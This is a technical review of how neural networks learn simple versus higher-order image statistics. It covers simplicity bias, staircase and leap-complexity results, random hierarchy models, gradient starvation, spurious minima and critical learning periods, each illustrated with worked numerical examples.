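They also built a network that adds up sine waves of fixed frequencies and learns only the strength and phase of each. When these are set at random, the network's output looks like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network, but the trained network was practically useless on new data. Gradient descent therefore does not create a useful preference for simple functions in every architecture.

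The activation function also affected which feature a trained network used. Teney and colleagues placed a band of colour next to handwritten digits, both of which predicted the label, and multiplied the input to each activation function by a constant. With tanh, sine and Gaussian functions, small constants made the colour easier to learn, and accuracy on the digit peaked at an intermediate constant. They also report that when an architecture favoured simple functions, training did not end in a complex solution even if the initial weights computed a complex function.

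In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) went further and learned the activation function itself. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed activation function, and an outer loop adjusted the function's shape to improve accuracy on held-out data. For classifying small images with a fully connected network, the learned activation function was hardly better than ReLU. Starting from ReLU, the search found a smooth variant close to GELU, which is already widely used. But when the network had to output the class number as a quantity, such as 7 for a picture of a 7, irregular activation functions improved accuracy and led the network to learn more complex functions.

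All these experiments concern how fast a function varies or how complex it is overall, and most used small fully connected networks. By their measures, a straight-line boundary that depends on a fourth cumulant is simple, so they cannot by themselves explain the order in which networks learn image statistics. Das and colleagues also question how much an untrained network's preference matters in the end. In their runs, the training methods that preserved the influence of the random start gave the least reliable accuracy, and Das and colleagues attribute good generalisation to the regularisation that builds up during training.

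### Common patterns and the amount of data

The data may also cause networks to learn low-order patterns first, either because these patterns are frequent or because they predict the label well. Biderman and colleagues raise the first possibility but do not test it. The lack of a useful first-order stage for house numbers fits the second.

The example y = x1x2 shows how frequency could reverse the order. Suppose the third pixel, x3, equals the label in a share q of images and is 0 in the rest. The initial pull on its weight is then about q/2, while the pull towards the pair is still 0.40/√d. The pull towards the pair is stronger if q is below 15 percent in a three-by-three colour patch, or below 1.4 percent in a whole CIFAR10 image.

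Frequency and predictive power cannot fully explain this example, though. In the original version, the pair was present in every image and always determined the label, whereas x3 agreed with the label only 80 percent of the time, yet gradient descent still favoured x3. A pattern's order therefore had a separate effect, at least for one random unit.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give the amount of data a larger role. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of N labels, given the images. Its length in bits is

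L + N · c,

where L is the cost of describing the rule and c is the average cost of each label once the rule is known. A simple rule has a small L but may have a large c. In the original example, a rule based on x3 leaves 0.72 bits per label, and the rule x1x2 leaves none. If the second rule took 1,000 more bits to describe, it would give the shorter total from about 1,400 images onwards.

They tested this by training networks to tell whether a coloured handwritten digit was at least 5. In one version, the colour matched the label 75 percent of the time and the digit always did. Networks relied on colour when trained on few images and on the digit when trained on more. In another version, the digit matched the label 85 percent of the time, but a column of pixels at the edge of the image contained one of 100 patterns that indicated how to interpret the colour. With enough images, the networks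 switched from the digit to this more complicated rule. Across all versions, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

The prediction is partly circular, because the researchers estimated L from how many examples a network needed to learn each feature by itself. The result is still informative, because these separate measurements predicted what happened when features competed. The researchers trained a fully connected network with AdamW, a variant of Adam, until its performance stopped improving, so the experiment shows how the preferred feature changes with the size of the dataset, not how it changes during a single run.

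Early in a run, the effects of more training steps and more data are hard to tell apart, because each step uses new images. For about 50 steps, or 6,400 images in batches of 128, ResNet18 did equally well whether it trained on the real images or on their Gaussian imitation. Refinetti and colleagues also varied the dataset size for their single neuron. With few examples, it did equally well on the rectangles whether it had trained on them or on their Gaussian imitation. Training on the imitation gave worse results only when there was more data, so a shortage of data alone can hide the value of higher-order statistics.

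### Separating the causes in one CNN

A direct test would vary statistical order, frequency and predictive power independently in the same CNN. Marty and colleagues' benchmark already controls a feature's complexity and its predictive power separately. To vary statistical order, one could place a small patch of four pixels, each +1 or −1, in a noisy image. In a first-order pattern, one pixel predicts the label and the other three are random. In a fourth-order pattern, only the product of all four predicts it. Both patterns have the same size and contrast.

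When a pattern is absent, its patch should be uniformly grey. If the patch contained random pixels instead, a rare but reliable pattern would produce exactly the same images as a common but unreliable one. Four combinations keep the correlation with the label fixed at 0.3:

| Order | Images with the pattern | Agreement with the label when present | Information about the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 65% | 0.07 bits |
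| 1 | 30% | 100% | 0.30 bits |
| 4 | 100% | 65% | 0.07 bits |
| 4 | 30% | 100% | 0.30 bits |

If a pattern's order determines when the network learns it, the network should learn both first-order patterns before either fourth-order one. If frequency determines this, the network should first learn the patterns present in every image, and if predictive power does, it should first learn the rare but reliable ones. Testing the network during training on images that contain only one pattern would show when it begins to use each.

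Repeating the runs from pre-trained weights would show how much the random start contributes, and repeating them with Muon on the full dataset would do the same for gradient descent. Training one network on the same 6,400 images over and over, and another on new images at every step, would separate the effect of the number of steps from that of the amount of data. If only the second network learned the fourth-order patterns, the first would have failed for lack of data.

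## When low-order patterns lead on to abstractions

Learning low-order patterns first can speed up the learning of higher-order ones. When the network's weights are still random, a pattern that depends on the product of many pixels produces almost no gradient. The gradient grows once the network has learned a simpler pattern that contains some of the same pixels. Theorists have shown this for sums of products and for artificial images whose parts are made of smaller parts.

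### Learning one pixel at a time

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare two targets for d independent pixels of +1 or −1:

x1x2x3 and x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3.

Both targets depend on three pixels, and any method that fits a weighted sum of fixed features needs at least about d³ examples to learn either one. A two-layer network that also trains its first layer can learn the second target from a number of examples proportional to d, but that is not enough for it to learn the first.

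A single hidden unit, ReLU(w·x − 1), is enough to show why. Without the −1, a product of three pixels would give no gradient. The weights start at +1/√d or −1/√d. As before, the pull on a weight is the average over images of the target times that weight's pixel, counting images where the unit is inactive as zero. The table gives the size of the pull on each weight from the term that introduces its pixel.

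| Stage | Pull on w1 | Pull on w2 | Pull on w3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 0.16 | 0.24/√d | 0.24/d |
| w1 has grown to 1 | learned | 0.24 | 0.17/√d |
| w1 and w2 have grown to 1 | learned | learned | 0.13 |

The term x1 acts on w1 at full strength from the first step. As in the two-pixel example, the pull on w2 depends on how much x1 affects whether the unit is active, which is very little at the start. Once w1 has grown, the unit is active mainly when x1 is bright, and the pull on w2 no longer shrinks as d grows. The same then happens to w3. For a whole CIFAR10 image (d = 3,072), the pull on w3 rises from 0.00008 to 0.13.

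If the target is x1x2x3 alone, the pull on all three weights is 0.24/d, and no weight grows early enough to increase the pull on the others. With all constants set to 1, the formula for a single product gives d², or 9.4 million examples, compared with about 3,000 for the staircase.

The merged-staircase property generalises this example. A target has this property if its products can be ordered so that each adds at most one new pixel. Abbe and colleagues prove that a very wide two-layer network that sees each example once can learn a target from about d examples only if the target has this property. The property is also sufficient for almost all choices of the coefficients.

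Class labels can have the property too. Suppose an image belongs to the class only if three parts are all present, which we write as x1 = x2 = x3 = 1. The label is then

−3/4 + (x1 + x2 + x3 + x1x2 + x1x3 + x2x3 + x1x2x3)/4.

Each part has a correlation of 0.25 with the label, so a network can begin with any of them.

The exceptions come from symmetry. For example, if the label equals pixel 2 when pixel 1 is bright and pixel 3 when pixel 1 is dark, it can be written as (x2 + x3 + x1x2 − x1x3)/2. The weights on pixels 2 and 3 grow together. While they are equal, the two product terms make opposite contributions to the gradient on w1, the weight on pixel 1, and these cancel.

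### Leap complexity

Many targets have larger gaps between their terms. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure the gaps with a number they call the leap. To find it, put the products in the most favourable order and count how many new pixels each one adds. The leap is the largest of these counts. It is 1 for x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3, 2 for x1 + x1x2x3, and 3 for x1x2x3. (For Gaussian inputs, a new variable counts as many times as its degree, as in the information exponent.)

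They conjecture that online SGD needs about d^(leap − 1) steps, or about d steps if the leap is 1, ignoring logarithmic factors. A product of four pixels has a leap of 4, so finding it in a whole CIFAR10 image would take about d³ steps, or 29 billion. If the target also contains the product of the first two pixels, the leap falls to 2 and the estimate falls to about 3,000 steps.

In one simulation, a two-layer network with 300 units learned the sum of x1 and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 of 100 pixels. It learned the terms in that order, with a plateau before each product. The products have leaps of 4, 4 and 5, which correspond to a million, a million and 100 million steps. By the same formula, learning the 14-pixel product without the other terms would take 10²⁶ steps.

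The conjecture covers fully connected networks learning targets that depend on a small, fixed number of inputs. The proof covers two-layer networks learning certain targets from Gaussian inputs, trained one layer at a time with modified SGD steps.

A low-order feature helps in this way only if it shares pixels with the higher-order one. In the earlier example with y = x1x2, a large weight on pixel x3 does not make x1 or x2 easier to find. Similarly, a network that has learned to detect a blue background is not necessarily closer to detecting a beak.

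### When two signals vary together

Correlations between features can help even if the features have no direction in common. They helped Bardone, Merger and Goldt's denoiser, which learned without labels. In *Sliding Down the Stairs*, Bardone and Goldt (2024) had already found the same effect in classification. Their networks distinguish pure Gaussian noise from a second class. This class has a shifted mean and the same two signals as the denoiser's images, λ along the easy direction u and ν along the hard direction v.

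For a single neuron, and without the shift in the mean, let p and q be the overlaps of its weights with u and v. While both are small, and leaving out minor terms, they follow

dp/dt = a p + c q,  dq/dt = c p + b q³,

where a and b are positive constants and c is positive only if λ and ν are positively correlated. Without this correlation, q starts near 1/√d and grows at a rate of only about d^(−3/2). With it, the growing overlap p also drives q. For d = 128, this cuts the number of examples from about d³, or 2.1 million, to about d log² d, or 3,000, with constants set to 1.

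As for the denoiser, the proof requires matching signs at the start, which occur in half of all runs. When the signs are opposite, the correlation at first pushes both towards zero. A wide network is likely to have some units with matching signs, and Bardone and Goldt did not see this problem in simulations with 512 ReLU units.

The correlation between λ and ν also makes v visible in the covariance. Bardone and Goldt therefore checked whether the network was learning more than second-order statistics by testing it on Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance. Its results on the real and the Gaussian data separated after about 10,000 steps, compared with more than a million when λ and ν were independent, so the network had learned the non-Gaussian signal itself sooner.

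On CIFAR10, the loss of the same kind of network fell smoothly, with no plateau between the Gaussian and non-Gaussian stages. Only the model with correlated signals reproduces this, not the one with independent signals. But the smoothness is weak evidence for correlated signals, since many small drops at different times would also add up to a smooth curve.

### A hierarchy small enough to write out

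An object is made of parts, and each part can look different from one picture to the next. In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) capture this with the random hierarchy model, which generates artificial data from a class label downwards.

Suppose an image is a row of four strokes, each of type a, b or c. Two neighbouring strokes depict a part, and two parts make an object.

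| Part or class | Interchangeable patterns |
|---|---|
| Part P | aa, ab, bc |
| Part Q | ac, bb, ca |
| Part R | ba, cb, cc |
| Class 1 | PP, PQ, QR |
| Class 2 | PR, QP, RQ |

An image of class 1 follows one of the class's three patterns, such as PQ. A stroke pair depicts each part, so with ab for P and ca for Q, the image is abca. Replacing ab with aa or bc would leave the class unchanged. Each class has 3 · 3 · 3 = 27 images, and no stroke pair depicts more than one part.

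A learner that sees the strokes and the class but not the parts can still discover the parts by counting. Images whose first two strokes are aa, ab or bc belong to class 1 in two thirds of cases. This share is one half for the three versions of Q and zero for those of R. Stroke pairs with equal shares probably depict the same part, so the learner can group them. It then only has to sort six pairs of parts into two classes.

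The last two strokes alone contain no information about the class, because P, Q and R each occur equally often there in both classes. A CNN can still recognise the parts in that position, because it applies the same filters to both pairs.

### How many images the counting takes

In general, the model has n_c classes and L levels, with m interchangeable patterns for each class or feature and v features per level. Cagnetta and colleagues choose the rules at random and ask how many images a network needs before the differences in class shares can be distinguished from chance variation.

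Fix a class and a position in the image. There are m^L sequences of choices that produce a patch there, spread over mv possible patches, so an average patch receives m^L/(mv) of them. Because the rules are random, the actual number varies from patch to patch by a relative amount of about

1/√(m^L/(mv)).

This variation is the signal. With N training images, about N/(n_c m v) belong to the class and show the patch, so random sampling changes the count by a relative amount of about

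1/√(N/(n_c m v)).

The signal and the noise are equal when N = n_c m^L.

For n_c = m = v = 8 and L = 3, this gives 8 · 8³ = 4,096 images. Each patch receives 512/64 = 8 sequences on average, so its frequency in a class typically deviates from the mean by 35 percent. Each class-patch pair occurs about 8 times in 4,096 images, so the sampling error is also 35 percent. If each pattern consists of two features, the model can generate 16.8 million different images, and training requires only one in 4,096 of them.

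CNNs with L + 1 layers, trained with SGD, followed this formula closely for many values of m and v and several depths, as did fully connected networks with more than L layers. Two-layer fully connected networks had to train on a large share of all possible images. Deep networks whose weights barely changed, as in the kernel theory, also needed impractically many images, so depth helped only when training could change the features.

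The CNNs became insensitive to swaps of interchangeable patterns at about the same training-set size for every level. This is plausible because the lowest level needs the most data. Once a network has identified the lowest-level groups, the remaining hierarchy has one level fewer, and the formula gives 512 images instead of 4,096. The experiment varied the amount of data, so it does not show the order in which a network learns the levels during a single run.

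The step from low-order patterns to abstractions depends on the weak correlation between small patches and the label. Cagnetta and colleagues removed this correlation by choosing rules under which every pattern, at every level, occurs equally often in all classes. Deep CNNs then stayed close to chance, particularly with more than two features per level, even after training on over 90 percent of all possible images. Parity is the simplest case of such a hierarchy. It has parts within parts, and a CNN with the right architecture can represent it, but gradient descent can't learn it in stages because none of its smaller parts correlates with the label.

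### Convolutional networks and transformers on the same hierarchy

A related task without class labels also shows the order in which networks learn the levels. Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, trained CNNs and transformers to predict the last symbol of a sequence from all the others, with new sequences at every step. The loss fell in stages as the networks used first only the neighbouring symbol, then larger and larger groups. At each stage, their internal features came to depend on which higher-level symbol a group stood for, and no longer on which of the interchangeable patterns represented it.

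The CNNs moved through the stages faster than the transformers. The correlation between two symbols weakens with every step along the tree that connects them, and a transformer has to detect the weak correlation between the last symbol and distant raw symbols. A CNN can learn the groups from the nearest patch, where the correlation is strongest, and apply them everywhere. It then compares the last symbol with distant higher-level features, which are fewer steps away in the tree. The number of examples needed to use ℓ levels of the hierarchy is proportional to m^(2ℓ+1) for a transformer and m^(ℓ+2) for a CNN. The table gives the thresholds for m = 4 and v = 16, with patterns of two symbols.

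| Levels in use | CNN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| 2 | 5,500 | 22,000 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 350,000 |

The measured losses decreased at the predicted rates. Training the transformer with SGD instead of Adam delayed the decrease in its loss by a constant factor but did not change the rate. Locally connected networks, which lack weight sharing, matched the CNNs for the first two stages and then fell behind, with a curve like the transformer's. Weight sharing therefore explains most of the CNNs' later advantage. The CNNs also benefited from filters that lined up exactly with the groups in the hidden tree, an alignment that photographs do not offer.

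### Training one layer at a time

If small patches correlate with the label, a network should be able to learn its lower layers before the upper ones exist. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2018), in *A Provably Correct Algorithm for Deep Learning that Actually Works*, built an algorithm on this idea:

1. Sort small image patches into clusters by appearance, and replace each patch with a code for its cluster.
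2. Train two linear layers on these codes to predict the label.
3. Discard the upper layer, keep the lower one, and repeat the procedure on its output.

For images from a hierarchy like the one above, they prove that the layer kept in step 3 gives nearly the same output for patches that depict the same part. Such patches tend to occur in the same places in the same classes, so their gradients are similar. The proof assumes that each kind of part has its own pattern of places and classes, and that data is unlimited.

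They also ran the algorithm on CIFAR10, repeating the steps twice. The accuracies below are for networks with the same kind of three-layer classifier on top.

| How the convolutional layers got their weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training of all layers together | 75.9% |
| Layer by layer | 73.4% |
| Random weights | 64.5% |
| Layer by layer, with random projections in place of step 2 | 58.6% |

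Layer-by-layer training closed more than three quarters of the gap between random and ordinary training, and it failed without the labels. So in photographs, the label provides a usable signal for low-level features before the network has any high-level ones. The test had only two rounds and reached an accuracy that is modest by current standards, so it is weaker evidence about whole objects.

Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, proved that a deep CNN can learn the random hierarchy model in this way. It needs about m^L examples, up to smaller factors, which matches the estimate from counting. Each layer learns to predict the label from a single patch, so every stage is an ordinary regression problem. They say the approach should work more generally under three conditions. The lower-level features must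 correlate with the label, the network must be able to identify them from that correlation, and a lower layer must not fit parts of the target that belong to higher levels. Later stages cannot correct a lower layer that fits those parts, because it no longer changes.

### Where a shallow network must partly succeed

These results suggest a limit on what depth can do. If gradient descent needs a low-order pattern to start from, a shallow network should also be able to use that pattern to do better than chance. In *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?* (2019), Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjecture that when shallow networks can do no better than chance, gradient descent will also fail to train a deep network, even one that could represent the solution perfectly.

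Their example is the Cantor set, which is built by removing the middle third of a line segment, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on. Positive examples lie in the pieces left at the end, and negative examples lie in the gaps. A deep network can represent this compactly by folding the pieces on top of one another, one level at a time.

A shallow network can already classify many of the negative examples correctly if they lie in the large early gaps, but if all of them lie in the smallest gaps, training a deep network fails as well. A ReLU network's output is a line with a bend wherever a unit switches on or off. After 20 rounds of removal, the remaining pieces cover only 0.03 percent of the segment, so a random network's bends almost certainly fall outside them. The output is then straight within each piece, and the positive and negative examples there balance, so the gradient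 is zero.

In experiments with two-dimensional versions of the set, deeper networks did better when the negative examples were spread evenly over the levels. Accuracy dropped sharply as these examples moved to the finest level. For another fractal, a triangle, this shift made no difference if the networks were wide enough.

*The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2021) proved part of the conjecture. If no three-layer network can do even slightly better than a constant guess, gradient descent on a deep network makes almost no progress. However, the width of the three-layer networks in the theorem may grow exponentially with the number of inputs. For whole images, networks that wide could approximate almost anything, so the theorem rules out little.

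A newer result shows how limited a shallow network's success can be. In *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, Ren, Wang and Lee (2026) study a target that adds up products of 2, 4, 8 and more pixels, each made from two products of the level below. With 1,024 pixels there are ten levels, each accounting for a tenth of the target's variance. They prove that a network whose depth grows with the number of levels can learn the whole target efficiently. With enough pixels, networks of any fixed depth cannot even approximate it if they have smooth activation functions, a reasonable width and weights that are not too large.

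This agrees with the conjecture, because a shallow network can still compute products of two pixels and explain a tenth of the variance. The deep network learns through a special procedure that trains one layer at a time and tests combinations of features it has already found. The theorem does not show that ordinary SGD would do the same.

### How well photographs fit

Photographs clearly meet the condition of partial success, because both the CNN with random filters and Bietti's fixed two-layer kernel did far better than chance on CIFAR10.

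The formula n_c m^L is harder to check, because nobody knows m or L for photographs. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest three levels (L = 3) and 5 to 15 interchangeable patterns (m), which gives between 1,250 and 33,750 images for the ten classes of CIFAR10, in line with what modern networks need. With four levels, the range would be 6,250 to 506,250, so the agreement depends heavily on the assumed number of levels.

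The hierarchy also leaves out much of what makes photographs difficult. In the model, each patch belongs to only one part, parts never overlap, and every version of a part is equally common. In a photograph, the same patch of brown fur could belong to a dog or a horse, one leg can hide another, and some views of an object are far more common than others. Ambiguous patches weaken the link between a patch and its part, which should raise the number of images needed. Uneven frequencies could lower that number for common patterns, since a network would see enough examples of them sooner. Cagnetta and colleagues expect that such data would have several characteristic training-set sizes instead of one.

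## When training stops at low-order features

A network that has learned a low-order feature does not always go on to learn a higher-order one. People often say it is then stuck in a local optimum. Theodosis, for example, describes SGD latching onto a simple classifier and having difficulty getting "unstuck". Being stuck can mean at least four things. The network may already fit the labels, so almost no gradient remains. It may be on a plateau near a saddle point, which it will eventually leave with more training. It may have reached a spurious local minimum, where more training does nothing. Or it may have trained on poor images early and formed features that later training does not repair.

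### When the easy feature already fits the labels

In the earlier example, the label is y = x1x2 and the pixel x3 agrees with it in 80 percent of images. If x3 instead agrees with y in every image, the network can classify all of them without using x1 or x2.

Image classifiers usually train with the cross-entropy loss. For two classes, it equals ln(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is the label times the network's output. A positive margin means the answer is correct, and the larger it is, the more confident the network is. Each image contributes to the gradient in proportion to 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.5 at the start, when m = 0, and 0.0067 when m = 5. Once x3 has raised all margins to 5, the gradient towards the pair is about 75 times smaller than at a margin of zero.

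Longer training may not be enough to learn the weaker feature, even though the gradient never reaches zero. Consider a small model with output a·x3 + 0.1·b·x1x2, where a and b start at zero. The factor 0.1 makes the pair x1x2 the weaker feature. Gradient descent raises b a tenth as fast as a, so the pair always contributes a hundredth as much to the margin as x3 does. Without x3, the pair would reach a margin of 5 after about 15,000 time units. With x3, the pair contributes only 0.1 by then and would need about 10²¹⁹ units to contribute 5.

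This changes if x3 is wrong on some images. If x3 agrees with the label on 80 percent of images, the best weight on x3 gives a margin of 1.4 where x3 is right and −1.4 where it is wrong. The misclassified images keep a strong gradient, and the average pull towards the pair falls only from 0.5 to 0.32. The gradient fades only if the network fits nearly all the training labels.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a related effect, in which the most frequent features of a class slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) define the term more generally to mean that strengthening one feature reduces the trained network's response to another. They prove that this happens when two features of unequal strength overlap slightly in the training examples. The proof assumes a very wide network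 with a fixed neural tangent kernel, cross-entropy loss and weight decay. It describes the end point of training, so training longer would not remove the effect.

They also trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden units on two groups of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the groups slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, the network relied almost entirely on the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, Adam, dropout (which switches off random units during training), batch normalisation and weight decay all failed to restore the curved boundary.

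### Digits stacked on photographs

The best-known image experiment of this kind is in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020). Each image had a handwritten digit above a CIFAR10 photograph. One class paired a 0 with a car, and the other paired a 1 with a truck. Either half alone was enough, or very nearly enough, to identify the class. GoogLeNet, a deep CNN, reached 95.4 percent accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

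They trained four kinds of deep CNN on the combined images. To find out which half a network used, they replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image, so that half no longer indicated the class. They then measured how well the network's scores separated the classes, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Test images | Score across the four CNNs and three choices of classes |
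|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.00 |
| Photograph randomised | 1.00 |
| Digit randomised | 0.50 to 0.54 |

The networks made almost no use of the photographs. This is consistent with the fading gradient, since the digit alone could bring the training loss close to zero. The average images of 0 and 1 differ clearly, which gives the networks a strong first-order feature. But the digits also have higher contrast than the photographs and vary less, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of statistical order.

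Shah and colleagues stopped training once the loss fell below 0.01. At that loss, a typical image still contributes about a fiftieth of its initial gradient, so longer training might have changed the result. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) tested longer training in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, using all ten digits and all ten CIFAR10 classes. They trained a ResNet-18 for 256 passes, then paired digits and photographs at random and fitted a simple classifier to the network's last-layer features to predict each photograph's class. The classifier's accuracy peaked at about 45 percent, compared with about 90 percent for a network trained on CIFAR10 alone, and fell by about 8 points between passes 64 and 256.

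That decline appeared when the simple classifier had a mild penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, accuracy held steady, but the classifier needed much larger weights. The features still contained the information about the photographs, but the signal was weaker.

Networks can also learn an easy feature that is less reliable than the alternatives. In another of Shah and colleagues' datasets, each example consisted of 50 numbers. A simple threshold on one number predicted the label with at most 95 percent accuracy. Each of the other 49 predicted it perfectly, but positive and negative examples alternated across seven bands of values. Fully connected networks learned the bands when the threshold number was absent, but when it was present they used only that number and reached about 95 percent accuracy on test data, even after a search over 180 combinations of training settings.

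The exceptions to the simple rule should have continued to produce a gradient. However, the networks fitted between 98 and almost 100 percent of the training labels, so they had apparently memorised most of the exceptions, which removes the gradient just as a perfect feature does.

Shah and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer and two useful inputs, one simple and the other with three bands. After training, the weights on the banded input have hardly moved, while those on the simple input are larger by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of inputs. The proof covers only a fixed number of steps, so the network might still learn to use the banded input later.

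### Getting a network to use the photographs

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, returned to the digit-and-photograph images with a four-layer fully connected network. After an ordinary training run, Yunis found the three strongest input directions of each weight matrix. Yunis then retrained the network from new random weights, using a modified gradient descent that kept it from using those directions. Each further round blocked another three directions per matrix in addition to the earlier ones.

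Yunis tested the networks by swapping the digits between the two classes while leaving the photographs and labels alone, and then by swapping only the photographs. In the first rounds, swapping the digits made the network misclassify nearly every image, while swapping the photographs made no difference. In late rounds, swapping the photographs caused errors on more than 60 percent of images. The strongest first-layer directions changed accordingly, from detecting whole digits to responding to finer and finer curves, and finally to the photographs.

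Training error was close to zero in every round, so the network has many solutions that fit the labels, including some that use the photographs. Ordinary training ends at one that uses the digits. Calling that solution a "local optimum" is misleading, because its training loss is already so low that hardly any solution could improve on it. The digit-based solution was also more accurate on new images of the same kind, since validation error rose as the network came to depend on the photographs.

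Two similar methods failed. In one, Yunis treated each weight matrix as one long list of numbers and only required the new list to be perpendicular to the old ones, a requirement the network can easily meet without learning anything new. The other, Muon, had helped a CNN pick up a faint pixel in Dragutinović and colleagues' experiment, but here it did not make the network use the photographs.

### Plateaus that end

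Suppose again that x3 agrees with y in 80 percent of images. A network that has learned only x3 gets 20 percent of its training images wrong. It may stay at that level for a long time because its weights on x1 and x2 are still small. More training will help if the network is near a saddle point, but how much more it needs depends on the escape time and the order of the pattern. Learning the parity of many pixels can take too long for any practical run.

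Measuring the curvature of the loss can reveal a saddle point if the loss curves downwards in some direction. But in a chain of three or more weights, the curvature is zero when all the weights are zero, so this check would not reveal a direction that lowers the loss.

Another possible check is to enlarge the small weights. In a chain of five weights, the remaining wait is proportional to 1/w³, so doubling each weight cuts the wait to about an eighth. At a local minimum, by contrast, the loss returns to its old value after a small disturbance.

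### A true spurious local minimum

Gradient descent can also end at a spurious local minimum. In *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2024) prove this for labels that are a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise. Above a certain number of training examples, which they call the optimisation threshold, training from small weights ends at a nearly linear function and never fits the noise, even if the network is wide enough to fit every label exactly.

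The reason lies in the first phase of training, when the weights are small and change direction much faster than they grow. With many examples, the average gradient turns each unit's weights toward one of two directions, depending on whether its output weight is positive or negative. Units whose output weights have the same sign are then active on the same examples, so each group acts as a single unit. Fitting the noise in individual labels would require units that switch on and off at many different places among the data, but each group converges to the least-squares fit for its half of the examples. Small changes to the weights don't alter which examples activate a unit, so they cannot improve on that fit.

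The theorem requires:

- a two-layer ReLU network with very small initial weights, whose output weights start out larger than the incoming ones,
- infinitely small gradient steps on a squared loss,
- inputs with a symmetric distribution and nearly equal variance in all directions, none of which lie too close to the plane where the true weighted sum is zero,
- a number of examples at least of order d³ log d, where d is the number of inputs.

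The result holds for networks of any width. In experiments with ordinary Gaussian inputs and less restrictive starting weights, the threshold was near 3,000 examples for five inputs and near 25,000 for ten, roughly the eightfold increase expected from a cubic law. If the same law held for 3,072 inputs, the threshold would be about 700 billion examples, while CIFAR10 has 50,000 training images. Boursier and Flammarion note that similar behaviour seems to appear with far less data in more complex tasks, such as training diffusion models.

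Even here, the network fails to fit only the noise in the labels, and its error on new data is much lower than that of networks that fit every training label. When the researchers generated labels with a network of five ReLU units, the trained network closely approximated those units and again failed to fit the noise. The theorem therefore proves that gradient descent can end at a spurious local minimum, but it is not evidence that this makes CNNs miss higher-order features.

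### Blurred images early in training

In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) tested whether a network can recover from a poor start. They trained a CNN on CIFAR10 images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarged again, which removes fine detail. After a set number of passes, they switched to sharp images and trained for 160 more passes, as many as an unimpaired network received.

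If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the final error was much higher, up to three times normal. A 40-pass period of blur did the most damage when it fell during rapid early learning, with a peak at around pass 30, and little or none later.

When the early images were upside down rather than blurred, or the class labels were scrambled among themselves, the network recovered quickly after the switch. Replacing the images with pure noise did less harm than blurring them. Achille and colleagues argue that this is because a network trained on blurred photographs learns that photographs have no fine structure, while one trained on noise learns nothing about photographs.

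The learning rate fell by 3 percent per pass, so by pass 60 it was 16 percent of its starting value, which could have made recovery harder. But the damage also appeared with a constant learning rate, although over a longer period. It occurred with Adam too, and in a ResNet-18, whose skip connections make vanishing gradients an unlikely cause. Adding convolutional layers made the damage worse.

To see what had changed inside the networks, the researchers measured Fisher information, which indicates how strongly the outputs depend on each weight. In normal training, this dependence was greatest in the middle layers. After long training on blurred images, it was greatest in the upper layers, and later training on sharp images did not shift it back. After a shorter period of blur, the network could still partly reorganise.

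To explain these results, Achille and colleagues suggest that training passes through narrow, sharply curved regions of the loss while features form, and that a network which has already passed through them cannot easily reorganise. They base this hypothesis on the rise and fall of Fisher information during training. A spurious local minimum does not explain the results well because, as they point out, a network should either fall into one or escape it, whereas the damage grew smoothly with how long the images were blurred.

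*Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) extends the experiment to networks with two input pathways. One pathway received the left part of each image and the other a blurred right part. The longer the blur lasted, the lower the final accuracy, but accuracy changed less than the network's use of the blurred side did, because the network could compensate with the clear side. Gradient starvation may contribute, since little gradient is left to repair the blurred side's pathway once the clear side fits most labels.

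These experiments show that early features can have lasting effects, but ordinary training uses sharp images from the first step, so fine detail is available as soon as the network can use it. Moreover, blur removes high spatial frequencies, not high statistical orders, so an 8-by-8 image still contains third-order and higher correlations among its coarse patches.

### Paths without barriers

Researchers once widely feared that local minima would make neural networks hard to train. Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2015), in *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems*, tested this by measuring the loss along a straight line from a network's initial weights θ0 to its final weights θ1, at points

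θ = (1 − α)θ0 + αθ1,

with α running from 0 to 1. In most of their models, the loss fell smoothly along the whole line. The CNN they trained on CIFAR10 had one wide but shallow barrier near the start, possibly because its initial weights were too large.

The loss was also nearly flat near the start, because the start is close to a saddle point. For example, in a chain of two weights whose product should be 1, the loss falls by only 2 percent over the first tenth of the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

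Goodfellow and colleagues chose networks that were already known to perform well, and they noted that less successful ones might encounter more obstacles. A smooth path to a solution also doesn't show that the solution is the most useful one. A network that learned only the digits in the stacked images could have an equally smooth path.

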